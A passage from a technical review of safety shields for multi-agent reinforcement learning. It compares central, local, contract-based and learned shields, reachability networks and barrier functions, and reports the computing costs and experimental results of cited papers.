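A merged shield needs much more computation as its group grows. On the warehouse floor, five separate pairs of robots have 5 × 500² = 1.25 million state-action pairs in total. If all ten robots gather in one place, their merged shield has to handle 500¹⁰, or about 10²⁷, before the limited look-ahead reduces the number that matter. Block shields are computed before training starts, whereas dynamic shields must be computed while the robots are moving, and the computation is slowest when the robots are most crowded.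 Xiao and colleagues describe their method as real-time but report no computing times, and four agents are too few to test it in a large crowd.

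## Experiments with a separate shield for each agent

Regional shields need messages at every step, so agents that can't exchange them in time each need a local shield. Finding such shields is undecidable in general, so every method restricts the problem. Most methods still begin with a calculation over joint states and have been tested on only two or three agents. One method avoids that calculation by having agents rely on one another's guarantees in a fixed order, and it protected a line of ten cars.

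### What independent permissions lose

Adalat and colleagues illustrate the basic difficulty with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1,1) is unsafe. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell, where 0 means "wait" and 1 means "enter". A central shield allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A local shield has no access to the other robot's choice, so it has to forbid entering. Both robots' shields do this, so neither robot ever enters the cell.

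If robot 2 promises to wait, robot 1's shield can allow both of robot 1's actions, which recovers part of the loss. The team keeps (0,0) and (1,0) but still loses (0,1), which matters if robot 2 has the urgent parcel. No pair of independent permissions can keep all three safe combinations, because if each robot may enter, both may enter at once.

The loss can grow with the size of the team. If ten robots surround the cell and at most one may enter, a central shield allows eleven joint actions, because either everyone waits or any one of the ten enters. Local shields allow only two, because they can let only one particular robot enter.

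Each agent's shield must also keep track of its own internal state. Some central shields change state according to what every agent has just done, which a single agent may not be able to observe. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) gives the example of agents that each control a valve and observe only whether water flows through the others. An open valve with no water flowing through it looks the same as a closed one, so an agent may be unable to tell which state the shield should be in.

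### Splitting a central shield

The same 2022 paper presents a program that turns any central shield into local ones. For each state of the central shield, the program picks one safe joint action, which gives every agent one permitted action. It then goes through the agents' other actions one at a time, permitting an action only if every new combination is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state from its observations. At the free cell, the program might start with both robots waiting. It can then permit robot 1 to enter, since robot 2 can only wait. After that, it can't permit robot 2 to enter, because both could then enter at once. The robot that the program considers first therefore gets the right of way.

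Melcer and colleagues tested separate shields with two agents on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Their central shield tracks only the agents' relative positions, so one shield serves all four maps. Computing it took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it into local shields took less than 30 seconds. In an average state, the central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the local shields allowed 22.07. The difference is small partly because the average includes many states in which the agents are too far apart to collide. The local shields blocked 72 per cent more joint actions than the central shield, 2.93 per state instead of 1.70.

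No agents collided under either kind of shield. Returns were mostly similar, with the clearest loss on the Pentagon map, where the average fell from about 89 with the central shield to about 81 with local ones. In another task, two particles with momentum had to change places without colliding or drifting too far apart. When the agents could observe positions but not speeds, they earned about 82 with local shields and about 71 with a central one. A later paper by the same researchers suggests that this is because a central shield may block an agent's action in one situation and allow it in another that looks identical to that agent, which makes the environment seem erratic to the learner. A local shield always allows the same actions when the agent's observations are the same.

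This method removes the need for communication, but it does not make the central shield easier to compute. Even for two agents on the grid maps, the synthesis program's output had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicate and unreachable states, and the version with momentum had 170,348. The time to split the central shield grows only linearly with its number of cases, but each check covers combinations of actions, so with ten robots and five moves each, adding one move to the last robot's list could require checking almost two million joint actions.

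Building the model also took human work. The researchers went through several versions of their abstraction, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had an accurate one. If the model is faulty, the local shields split from the central shield will be faulty too.

### Agents with different views

The splitting program assumes that all agents receive the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this assumption. Its example has two agents, each with actions a and b. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The team is safe if agent 2's shield prescribes a in both states, because agent 1 can adapt its own choice. If agent 1's shield prescribes a in both states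 instead, agent 2 has to choose a in one and b in the other without knowing which state it is in.

The permissions for different states must be compatible. The program first computes a central shield. For each state, it then lists every way of giving the agents independent permissions that is safe and as permissive as possible, and selects one. After a given observation, an agent may take an action only if the selected permissions allow it in every state that could have produced that observation. At least one action must remain for every observation. The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of states, so the researchers write these conditions as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver. A solution gives a shield with an absolute guarantee. If there is no solution, a shield that remembers more of the past may still exist.

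The hardest tests use two agents that see only neighbouring cells and must move at every step. Each carries a flashlight that reveals the other agent for one step if it is within five cells, and then has to recharge. The simpler ways of splitting a shield fail in these tests, but the SAT method succeeds. It does better when the shields may also use earlier observations. The table shows results for a six-by-six grid with random starting positions.

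| Earlier observations used | SAT variables | Time to split the shield | Reward, 3-step recharge | Reward, 6-step recharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,106 | under 0.1 seconds | 65.4 | −23.8 |
| 1 | 602,990 | 3 seconds | 74.9 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 25.8 million | 273 seconds | 74.4 | 62.9 |

With a central shield, the agents earned 84.7 and 76.9 in the two cases. Without a shield, they earned about 83 in both, with five to seven safety violations per 100 episodes. Memory therefore recovers much of the reward that agents lose when the flashlight recharges slowly. However, each additional observation remembered multiplied the number of variables by about 40. Going from one observation to two multiplied the time needed to split the shield by about 90, and at that rate a third would take roughly seven hours. These times exclude computing the central shield, which often took far longer than splitting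 it.

This abstraction has only 2,400 states. A third agent would multiply that number and add its own observations and permissions to the formula. Melcer and colleagues leave scaling to larger abstractions to future work and suggest symbolic methods for it.

Another way to use memory is to have a person write down how the team should stay safe over time. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, provide a process algebra, a small language for writing such descriptions. A description lists the joint states that the team may enter next, then those it may enter after that, and so on, with branches and loops. In their simplest example, two agents know where they start but see nothing. A local shield without memory could not help them, because every moment looks the same. A description with three steps gives each agent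 a timetable, and by following it both reach their targets without colliding.

The program compiles the description into a global machine that tracks which joint states are possible, and then into one local machine per agent. Each state of a local machine is a set of global-machine states that fit what the agent has observed. The agent may take only actions that are safe in every state in that set. If no such action exists, the shield fails to offer one.

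Yang and Yoshida tested two and three agents on random grids ranging from three by three to five by five cells. In the runs below, agents with the most permissive shield chose at random among the actions it allowed. The four-by-four grids had nine obstacles, which left seven free cells, and the three-by-three grid had three obstacles.

| Agents | Grid | How far agents see | Runs in which all arrived | Runs in which the shield offered no action |
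|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 × 4 | own target only, no surroundings | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 1 cell | 29.2% | 36.3% |

No shielded run ended in a collision, while random agents without a shield collided in 73 to 99 per cent of runs. But with three agents and a view of one cell, the shield failed in more than a third of runs, and a physical robot would then need a fallback action, which the guarantee does not cover. A more cautious shield always had an action available, usually "stay where you are", but the agents reached the targets in at most 5.5 per cent of runs.

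In the worst case, the number of states in each local machine is doubly exponential in the number of joint states, because the global machine tracks sets of joint states and each local machine tracks sets of those sets. Most of these sets never arise on such small grids. The paper does not report computing times or show how quickly the machines grow.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute each local shield directly from a small model that contains only what one agent observes. They tested this on a line of cars in which an uncontrolled lead car speeds up and slows down at random. Each following car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and once a second it brakes, coasts or accelerates. Every distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

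If each car is responsible only for the distance in front of it, local shields still do not exist for most of the cars, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it. A crash stops both cars, and the car that was hit can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Letting it observe the car behind would not help, because even if it saw the crash coming, it could not be sure of avoiding it.

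Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee without any assumptions that it never hits the car in front. The shield of the second-last car can assume this guarantee, so its model can leave out crashes from behind. It then gives the same guarantee to the next car, and so on up the line. In general, the agents are numbered 1 to n, and the shield of agent i may assume only what agents 1 to i − 1 guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if every local shield exists under these assumptions and at least one joint action always remains, the shields together enforce the rule for the whole team. The agents don't have to communicate while they run, because the guarantees are already part of their shields.

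The researchers also tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled. They stopped the program after 12 hours, when it had completed less than 3 per cent of the work. When they lowered the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. At 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds. All the controlled cars face the same local problem, so the researchers could use this shield for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten, and adding an eleventh car would require no further computation.

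This is the clearest comparison in the literature between central and local computation. The sizes of the models explain most of the difference. With these accelerations, speeds between −10 and 20 metres a second can take 16 values, and distances change in whole metres. A local shield covers about 51,000 combinations of speeds and distances, a central shield for three cars about 160 million, and one for ten cars about 6 × 10³². Other programs handle models with more than 160 million states, so a faster program could probably compute the three-car shield, but no plausible improvement would make the ten-car shield computable.

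The tradeoff is that local shields permit fewer behaviors than a central shield. A central shield could let two cars drive close together if they always brake at the same moment. A local shield has to leave enough room in case the car in front brakes while its own car is still accelerating.

### Learning behind ordered promises

The order also makes learning easier. Since no car can hit the one in front, what a car observes depends only on its own actions and on the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train the cars one at a time from front to back, starting directly behind the leader, so that each car learns behind cars that have finished training. They call this cascading learning. If each car's best policy is unique and the training finds it, no car's result can improve without making another's worse. The total may still be worse than the best the team could achieve, because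 each car pursues its own goal.

They measured cost by adding up the distances between cars over 100 seconds, so driving closer together is better.

| Method, ten cars | Shield | Total cost | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Yes | 71,871 | 80 metres |
| One learner that controls all cars | Yes | Slightly below random | Almost 80 metres |
| Cascading learning, best result | Yes | 26,435 | 29 metres |
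| MAPPO, best result | No | 16,854 | 19 metres |

The learner that controls all the cars chooses among 3⁹, or 19,683, joint actions, and more training did not improve its performance. A large number of agents can thus make learning hard even when the shields require little computation.

The researchers ran MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training teams, without a shield and added a penalty for every step in an unsafe state. They started with a penalty of 100 and doubled it until safety began to get worse, which led them to 1,600. Most of the resulting policies were poor, often with costs above 100,000, because the cars kept breaking the rule. But the best policy had a cost 36 per cent lower than that of the best shielded one. Under this policy, the cars drove very close together and risked crashing. The comparison does not isolate how much the safety guarantee adds to the cost, because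 the two policies also came from different learning algorithms.

In a second test, a simulated chemical plant, the shielded agents performed best. Ten production units pass liquid to one another and to two consumers. Each agent opens and closes the inflows of one tank, observes only that tank's level and a shared clock, and cannot stop liquid from flowing out. No tank may reach its limit of 50 litres, and the two tanks that supply the consumers must never run empty. One of these two has an outside supplier that may deliver less than the consumer takes, so its shield cannot guarantee this alone and must assume that the tanks feeding it don't run empty either.

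Brorholt and colleagues therefore added a guarantee that every unit stays above zero, starting with the three that rely only on outside suppliers. Two types of local shield were enough for all ten units, and computing them took less than a second. With cascading learning, buying from outside cost 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded learner running the whole plant and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO policy. Here too, the guarantees made the local shields stricter than the original rule, which lets the first eight tanks run empty.

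The two examples don't fully show the method's limits. Engineers have to invent the promises, which the paper calls "an art", and order them so that no agent relies on a later one. Each agent must also depend on only a few others. Each car in the line always has the same single neighbour in front, but a warehouse robot may meet any of the others. A shield that has to account for three nearby robots covers four positions, so computing it is about as hard as computing a central shield for four robots in the same area.

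### Promises that depend on one another

Sometimes no order works. If two tanks supply each other, and each can avoid running empty only if the other does, neither shield can come first. Letting each shield assume the other's guarantee would also be a mistake. Each guarantee would apply only while the other tank was not empty, so both tanks could run empty at the same moment, and the plant could fail, without either guarantee being violated.

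Adalat and colleagues allow such circular promises by checking all of them together. Their "contract" gives each agent one promise in the safety part of LTL. The program accepts a contract if the promises together imply the rule for the whole team and the agents can keep all of them from the start. To check that they can, it runs a backward pass like the one for a safety game. W₀ contains every state of a combined model, and each pass shrinks the set:

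Wₖ₊₁ = the states in which no promise is broken and each agent i can have a non-empty list of actions Rᵢ such that every joint action in R₁ × … × Rₙ leads only to states in Wₖ

If the starting state is in the resulting winning region, the contract is certified and the lists become the agents' local shields. This avoids the circular mistake because the argument moves forward in time. If all promises hold now, they all hold at the next step whatever the agents choose from their lists, and suitable lists exist again. No promise can therefore fail, either alone or at the same time as another.

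Certification still requires building a joint product, whose states are tuples (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the joint state of all agents and each qᵢ is the state of the automaton for one promise. With two-state automata, four robots on the warehouse floor would have up to 1.6 billion such states, 16 times the number of joint positions. The check is no easier than solving a central safety game, because a single safe joint action already counts as a set of lists with one action each. The program repeats the check for every candidate contract whose promises imply the rule. Local shields with circular promises therefore reduce communication during use, but the computation beforehand still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

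The lists can depend on the whole combined state, so separate shields reduce communication only if each agent can work out its own list from what it has observed and which contract is in force.

The benefit is that the team can do things that ordinary local shields would forbid. In one test environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary local shield never lets it enter either doorway, because either holder might step off its plate. If both holders are guaranteed to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through.

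The appendix gives the team sizes and the results of the search for contracts:

| Environment | Learning agents | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 | 12,001 | 22 |
| Level-based foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 |
| Routing on a grid | 2 | 4,097 | 81 |
| Warehouse queue | 2 | 1,369 | 16 |
| Doors and plates | 3 | 2 | 1 |

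In every environment except the warehouse, the number of contracts considered is one more than the preset cap, so the search may have missed better contracts. The environments are also small. The car platoon, for example, is a reduced version of the one Brorholt and colleagues used, with three cars instead of ten, speeds from 0 to 2 instead of −10 to 20, and a maximum distance of 20 instead of 200.

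A certified contract may still lead to poor rewards, so during training a separate program tries the certified contracts for a few episodes at a time and increasingly favours those with high recent rewards. The program cannot endanger the agents, because it uses only certified contracts and switches only between episodes. The team can reach the best safe policy only if some contract in the library permits it.

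In three of the six environments, no ordinary local shields existed for the full rule. In the other three, contracts raised the reward close to that of a shielded team under central control. A million training steps with contracts took between 30 minutes and just over an hour, about the same as with ordinary local shields. These times exclude the search and certification, for which the paper reports no times, so the experiments don't show how the computation grows with the number of agents.

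### Shields learned from violations

All the methods described so far need a model of the environment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) describes formal methods as hard to scale to large environments with many agents, and reinforcement learning as often able to handle such environments but without any guarantees. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) combines the two by training neural networks to act as local shields. The networks need only a record of which joint actions caused a violation, not a model or a written safety rule.

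For every state s, agent i's network gives each of the agent's actions a score Fᵢ(s,aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. During training, the method combines these into a score for the joint action:

F(s,a) = max(D(s,a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s,aᵢ))

Here D is another learned function. Training pushes F towards 1 for joint actions that turned out to be safe and towards 0 for those that caused a violation. F can never be lower than the smallest individual score, so if F is close to 0 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's score must be close to 0 too, and the shield blocks that agent's part of the joint action.

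D accounts for the safe behaviour that independent permissions have to exclude. Suppose the networks have learned to let robot 1 choose at the free cell and make robot 2 wait. It would also be safe for only robot 2 to enter, but robot 2's score for entering is low. D can give that joint action a high score without changing the permissions. The method divides each agent's scores by the largest of them, so at least one action always scores 1 and every agent has a permitted action.

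An agent looks only at its own actions when it uses the shield, so the method avoids both the central safety game and the list of joint actions.

In exchange, it gives up the guarantee, because the networks can learn that an action is dangerous only after violations have occurred, and mistakes may remain when training ends. Melcer and colleagues report that the learned shields significantly reduced violations in tests on a grid and in a cooking game based on Overcooked. The method also assumes that every agent observes the full state and that every state has a safe joint action. It learns only whether an action causes an immediate violation, so it would let a robot enter the dead-end aisle while the cart is close.

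Training the shield and the agents together also caused numerical errors. The learning algorithm sometimes made a favoured action about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next best, and if the shield then learned to block that action, the sudden change produced enormous updates. The researchers had to limit how strongly the agents could prefer one action so that the agents could still switch to another when the shield changed.

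## Experiments in continuous and high-dimensional state spaces

Each robot on the warehouse floor had 100 possible positions. A real robot's position, speed and heading vary continuously, so a backward pass has no finite list of states to work through. Engineers can divide each variable's range into intervals, but the resulting grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for a single robot. They can avoid the grid by training a neural network or by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. These methods have handled far more variables and agents than a grid can, but their guarantees depend on a function that someone has to find and check.

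### The size of a grid

A grid that divides each of d variables into k intervals has k^d cells. With 100 intervals per variable, that is 10,000 cells for two variables, a million for three and 10¹² for six, which take up eight terabytes at eight bytes per cell. A car on a flat surface has about five variables: two for its position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. Each additional car therefore multiplies the number of cells by 100⁵, or ten billion, whereas each additional robot on the warehouse floor multiplied the number of joint positions by only 100.

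Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the continuous counterpart of a safety game, traditionally relies on such a grid. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, describe it for a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x,u,d), where u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance, such as wind or a hostile vehicle. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. V(x,t) is the smallest value that l reaches between time t and a final time T if the controller tries to keep it large and the disturbance tries to make it small. It satisfies

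min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, where H = max_u min_d ∇V · f(x,u,d),

and V(x,T) = l(x).

The term ∂V/∂t + H is the rate at which V changes along the path when both sides play optimally. Before the closest approach to danger, V stays constant and this rate is zero. At the closest approach, V equals the current distance, so l(x) − V is zero. States with V ≤ 0 are those from which the disturbance can force a failure before T, and the remaining states correspond to the winning region. The program sets V = l at time T and works backwards, updating every grid point at each time step.

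Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit of this method at about five variables. Attempts with seven had used very coarse grids, where numerical errors built up quickly. Five years later, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, still described systems with more than six variables as intractable on a grid.

Recording only relative positions, which shrank the model of robots in a corridor, also helps near this limit. In a standard test problem, one aircraft pursues another at the same constant speed. Their relative position and heading can be described with three variables, and a grid with 101 points per variable has about a million points. Describing each aircraft separately takes six variables, which requires about 10¹² points at the same resolution. But three aircraft need six variables even in relative coordinates.

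### Shields on a partition

A shield for a continuous system can also be computed from a safety game whose states are the cells of a grid. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compute such shields for systems whose variables change smoothly but sometimes jump. In their main example, a player must keep a ball bouncing by deciding ten times a second whether to hit it. The state is the ball's height and velocity, and the velocity reverses whenever the ball lands.

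The game includes a transition from one cell to another if some state in the first cell can lead to some state in the second. A shield that is safe for the cells is then safe for every state inside them. Finding the transitions is hard because each cell contains infinitely many states. For systems with complicated motion, no program can always decide whether a given transition exists. The program JuliaReach instead includes every transition that might exist, so the resulting shield is safe by construction. This took 41 hours for the ball, with 3.6 million cells.

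Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and include the transitions they observe. With 16 points per cell, this took 19 minutes on the same grid. The guarantee is only statistical, because sampling can miss a transition. On a grid of 900,000 cells with four points per cell, the researchers found a run in which the shield failed. With 16 points per cell, they found no failure in a million runs of an agent that acted at random.

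The number of sample points also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With four points per variable, a cell has 16 points if there are two variables and 4,096 if there are six. The slowest of the paper's examples was an industrial oil pump, which had the most variables. On a grid of 1.1 million cells, its shield took 32 minutes to compute with two points per variable and more than five hours with four. None of the examples had more than one controlled agent.

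Using fewer, larger cells saves time but can leave no shield. If one state in a cell can reach danger under each action, the whole cell counts as unsafe, and the unsafe region can spread until it covers the grid. JuliaReach found no shield for the ball with 900,000 cells, although one existed with 3.6 million.

### Coordinates that fit the motion

A grid can be much coarser if its lines follow the motion of the system. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, illustrate this with an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance. The corners of square cells cut across the object's path, so on a coarse grid each cell contains some state that leads to an unsafe cell, and the backward pass discards every cell. If the grid instead uses the object's angle and its distance from the centre, only the cells that overlap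 the obstacle are unsafe, because the object's distance never changes.

For the bouncing ball, the researchers replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. They kept velocity as the second variable because the player can hit the ball only when it is high enough, and energy alone does not determine its height.

| System | Cells, original coordinates | Cells, new coordinates | Time, original | Time, new |
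|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 | 400 | under 1 s | under 1 s |

The реduction in cells for the ball is uncertain because the 2023 paper reported 3.6 million cells for a 19-minute run, not 520,000, but it is a factor of several hundred or more by either count. In these tests, the learned controllers earned slightly more reward with the new shields.

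The ball has two variables in both coordinate systems, so the new grid has fewer cells only because each cell is larger. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the base is much smaller. If one player had to keep three balls in the air, a joint grid would have 520,000³, or about 10¹⁷, cells in the old coordinates and 650³, or about 270 million, in the new ones. With five balls, even the new grid would have about 10¹⁴ cells.

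Finding suitable coordinates also takes work. The researchers knew of no useful constant quantity for the pole on the cart, so they ran three steps of the backward pass on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting boundary, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. They also cut the number of variables from four to two by leaving out the cart's position and speed, since the safety rule concerned only the pole. This probably reduced the computation more than the new coordinates did. The later tool *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) also lets engineers choose a different cell width for each variable, so they can use small cells only where the boundary requires them.

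### Neural networks in place of the grid

Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. During training, their program draws random states and times, measures how far the left side of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is from zero, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Only the values at the final time, where V equals l, are known in advance.

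Training took 16 hours for a problem with three variables, 17 for six, 20 for nine and 25 for ten. In the three-variable problem, the network misclassified 0.43 per cent of the volume. The six-variable problem was the same two-aircraft chase as the three-variable one, but with separate coordinates for each aircraft. V was therefore no more complicated, so the six-variable result is weak evidence that the method scales to more agents.

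The nine-variable problem, in which one of three vehicles (the pursuer) tries to cause a collision between any two, provides better evidence. To avoid computing on a large grid, engineers usually compute an unsafe set for each pair of vehicles and combine the results. Bansal and Tomlin found states that every pairwise calculation marks as safe, but from which the pursuer can force the other two to collide. The Pac-Man shield had the same weakness because it treated the ghosts separately.

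Later tests showed that training can fail even on small problems. In one test, with a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling and has two changing variables and one fixed parameter, DeepReach marked nearly every state as safe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Contract2Reach* that even at DeepReach's best learning rate, 81 per cent of the states it marked as safe were unsafe. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) attributes the failure of standard training on a spacecraft docking problem to a training signal that almost vanishes over most of the state space and to errors for short time horizons that build up as the horizon grows.

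Feng and colleagues add approximate values from model predictive control. From each of a few hundred or more starting states, their program simulates many sequences of actions, keeps the best, and records how close it came to failure. The network then learns from both these values and the equation. On the drone problem, the verified safe set covered 24.6 per cent of the state space, close to the true safe set's 26.2 per cent.

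Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, instead draw training states from the paths the system would follow under the network's current policy. They compared their method, Steer2Reach, with that of Feng and colleagues on one graphics processor. Overlap in the table is the volume shared by the predicted and actual safe sets, divided by the volume of their union. The actual safe set contains the states from which the learned controller stays safe.

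| Problem | Variables | Model-predictive guidance: minutes | Overlap | Steer2Reach: minutes | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 1.3 | 0.969 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Two-vehicle pursuit | 3 | 6.3 | 0.991 | 3.2 | 0.985 |
| Racing car | 7 | 306 | 0.960 | 106 | 0.736 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 118 | 0.988 | 87 | 0.954 |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | 83 | 0.983 | 51 | 0.988 |

The racing car problem takes the longest to compute, although two other problems have more variables. The car steers differently at low and high speeds, and the track's edge gives the unsafe region a complicated shape. Feng and colleagues conclude that computing time depends mainly on the problem's complexity, and less on the number of variables.

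The 40-variable problem is unusually regular. It has one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers", and its target region depends only on the square of the publisher's variable and the average of the squares of the others. Park and Tu tested the same problem with up to 500 variables. Eight cars at a junction would also have 40 variables, but V would have to reflect every way the cars can obstruct one another. Success on the publisher problem is therefore little evidence that the networks could learn V for the cars.

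The methods also give up some generality. Calculating H requires solving a small game between the controller and the disturbance at every sampled state. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) notes that existing neural methods usually assume a formula for the game's solution. Such a formula exists for most mechanical systems, as Bansal and Tomlin point out, but not for all systems.

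Most of these problems also use a time horizon of only about one second. This is enough if the unsafe set stops growing within that time, as it does for a drone with strong motors. Otherwise, a state that the network correctly marks as safe over that horizon may still lead to an unavoidable crash a little later.

### Errors near the boundary

A learned V will be wrong somewhere, so Feng and colleagues test it before use. They simulate the learned controller from randomly chosen states, then count a state as safe only if V exceeds a threshold δ instead of zero. They choose δ so that, with very high confidence, at most 0.1 per cent of the states in the verified set are unsafe.

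This limits the error for a state drawn at random, but an agent doesn't visit states at random. A racing car rewarded for speed spends much of its time near the edge of what is safe, where small errors in V change whether a state is classified as safe. It may therefore enter unsafe states much more often than once in a thousand.

Lee and colleagues show that a network can score well on average over the whole space and still get the boundary wrong in many places. On their 40-variable problem, the network trained with model predictive control had an overlap of 0.983, and only 0.25 per cent of the states it marked as positive were wrong. But when they examined 100 flat slices through the space, its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72 and was missing in nine. These slices make up a negligible part of the 40-dimensional volume, so they hardly affect the average. Their own method, which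 trains a separate network for each short time interval, got the number of curves wrong in 27 slices and always found a boundary, but 3 per cent of the states it marked as positive were wrong.

Another approach is to bias the errors towards caution. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to solve a shifted version of the equation, with a safety margin ε. The exact solution of the shifted equation never marks an unsafe state as safe, and it lies below the true V by at most ε times the remaining time. In tests with three to thirteen variables, this method missed fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than DeepReach and a more recent variant, but it is somewhat less permissive.

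The proof applies to the exact solution, which the network only approximates. Givens and colleagues also prove that shifting the threshold by a suitable amount makes the learned set safe if the network's largest error in the equation is known. But finding that error requires checking every state. A finite sample gives only a probabilistic estimate, so even the cautious method has no absolute guarantee.

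### Shields over continuous actions

When a car can choose any acceleration and steering rate, a shield cannot check each action and remove the unsafe ones. It can instead use a function V that indicates both how close the car is to danger and how to escape. Far from danger, the shield accepts any action. As V approaches zero, the shield either switches to the action that raises V fastest or gradually blends the proposed action with it.

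Feng and colleagues tested blending on the simulated racing car. They trained a driver to imitate an expert and ran it from 30 starting points for up to 25 seconds each. Without the shield, the driver left the track in every run, after 36 metres on average, but with the shield it never did and covered 187 metres on average. Computing the safe action took about two milliseconds, compared with 39 for model predictive control.

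The five hours of training therefore make later decisions fast. The results are strong evidence that a learned shield can help a single vehicle, though 30 runs without a crash cannot rule out a failure rate of several per cent. The experiment also had no other cars on the track.

### Barrier functions and quadratic programs

A barrier function h is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. To keep the system inside, the controller makes sure at every moment that

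dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines collision avoidance as ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > r for every pair of robots, where pᵢ is the position of robot i and r is a safe distance. A natural barrier function for a pair is h = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² − r². Suppose two robots are 2 metres apart, r is 1 metre, α is 1 per second, and each robot can change its velocity instantly. Then h is 3, and if the robots approach each other at a combined speed of c metres per second, h falls at a rate of 4c. The barrier condition limits this rate to αh, which is 3, so c can be at most 0.75. If both robots want to drive towards each other at 1 metre per second, the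 smallest correction slows each to 0.375 metres per second.

In the general case, this correction minimizes the sum of squared changes to the proposed actions while satisfying the condition for every pair of robots. If the robots' motion depends linearly on their actions, each condition is linear in the actions, and the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time. For n robots with m inputs each, the program has nm variables and n(n − 1)/2 pairwise constraints.

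| Robots with two inputs each | Variables | Pairwise constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 45 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 499,500 |

The program never lists joint states or joint actions, so it avoids the exponential growth. If each robot can have at most six others close enough to matter, 1,000 robots need at most 3,000 pairwise constraints. But some rules can't be split into pairs. Garg and colleagues give the example of keeping a team's communication network connected, which depends on all the robots' positions at once.

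The robots can also divide the work by each taking responsibility for half of every pairwise condition. Each robot then solves its own quadratic program, with m variables and at most n − 1 constraints, and needs to know its neighbours' positions but not their planned actions. In the example, each robot could approach at no more than 0.375 metres per second, even if the other stood still, whereas a central program would let the moving robot drive at 0.75 metres per second. As with local shields in grid worlds, the team is more cautious when the robots don't share their planned actions.

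All of this assumes a suitable h is already available. The distance function above fails for vehicles with momentum. A car travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake by at most 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so h must depend on speed. Givens and colleagues point out that someone has to provide or learn the barrier function beforehand, whereas reachability derives V from the dynamics and the unsafe set. V can often serve as a barrier function, but the cost of computing it on a grid again grows exponentially.

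Limited acceleration can also make the pairwise constraints contradict one another, as separate shields against two carts can, and the quadratic program then has no solution. Even when a solution exists, the robots may stop making progress. Two robots that meet head-on can slow down indefinitely without either going around the other, because the program optimizes only for the current moment.

### Learned barrier functions for large teams

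When researchers can't write down a barrier function, they can train a neural network to act as one. The training penalises the network if its output is negative at safe states or positive at unsafe ones, or if it violates the condition on dh/dt at sampled states. For teams, the network usually takes as input a graph that links each agent to the neighbours and obstacles within its sensing range. Every agent uses a copy of the same network, so the team can grow without retraining.

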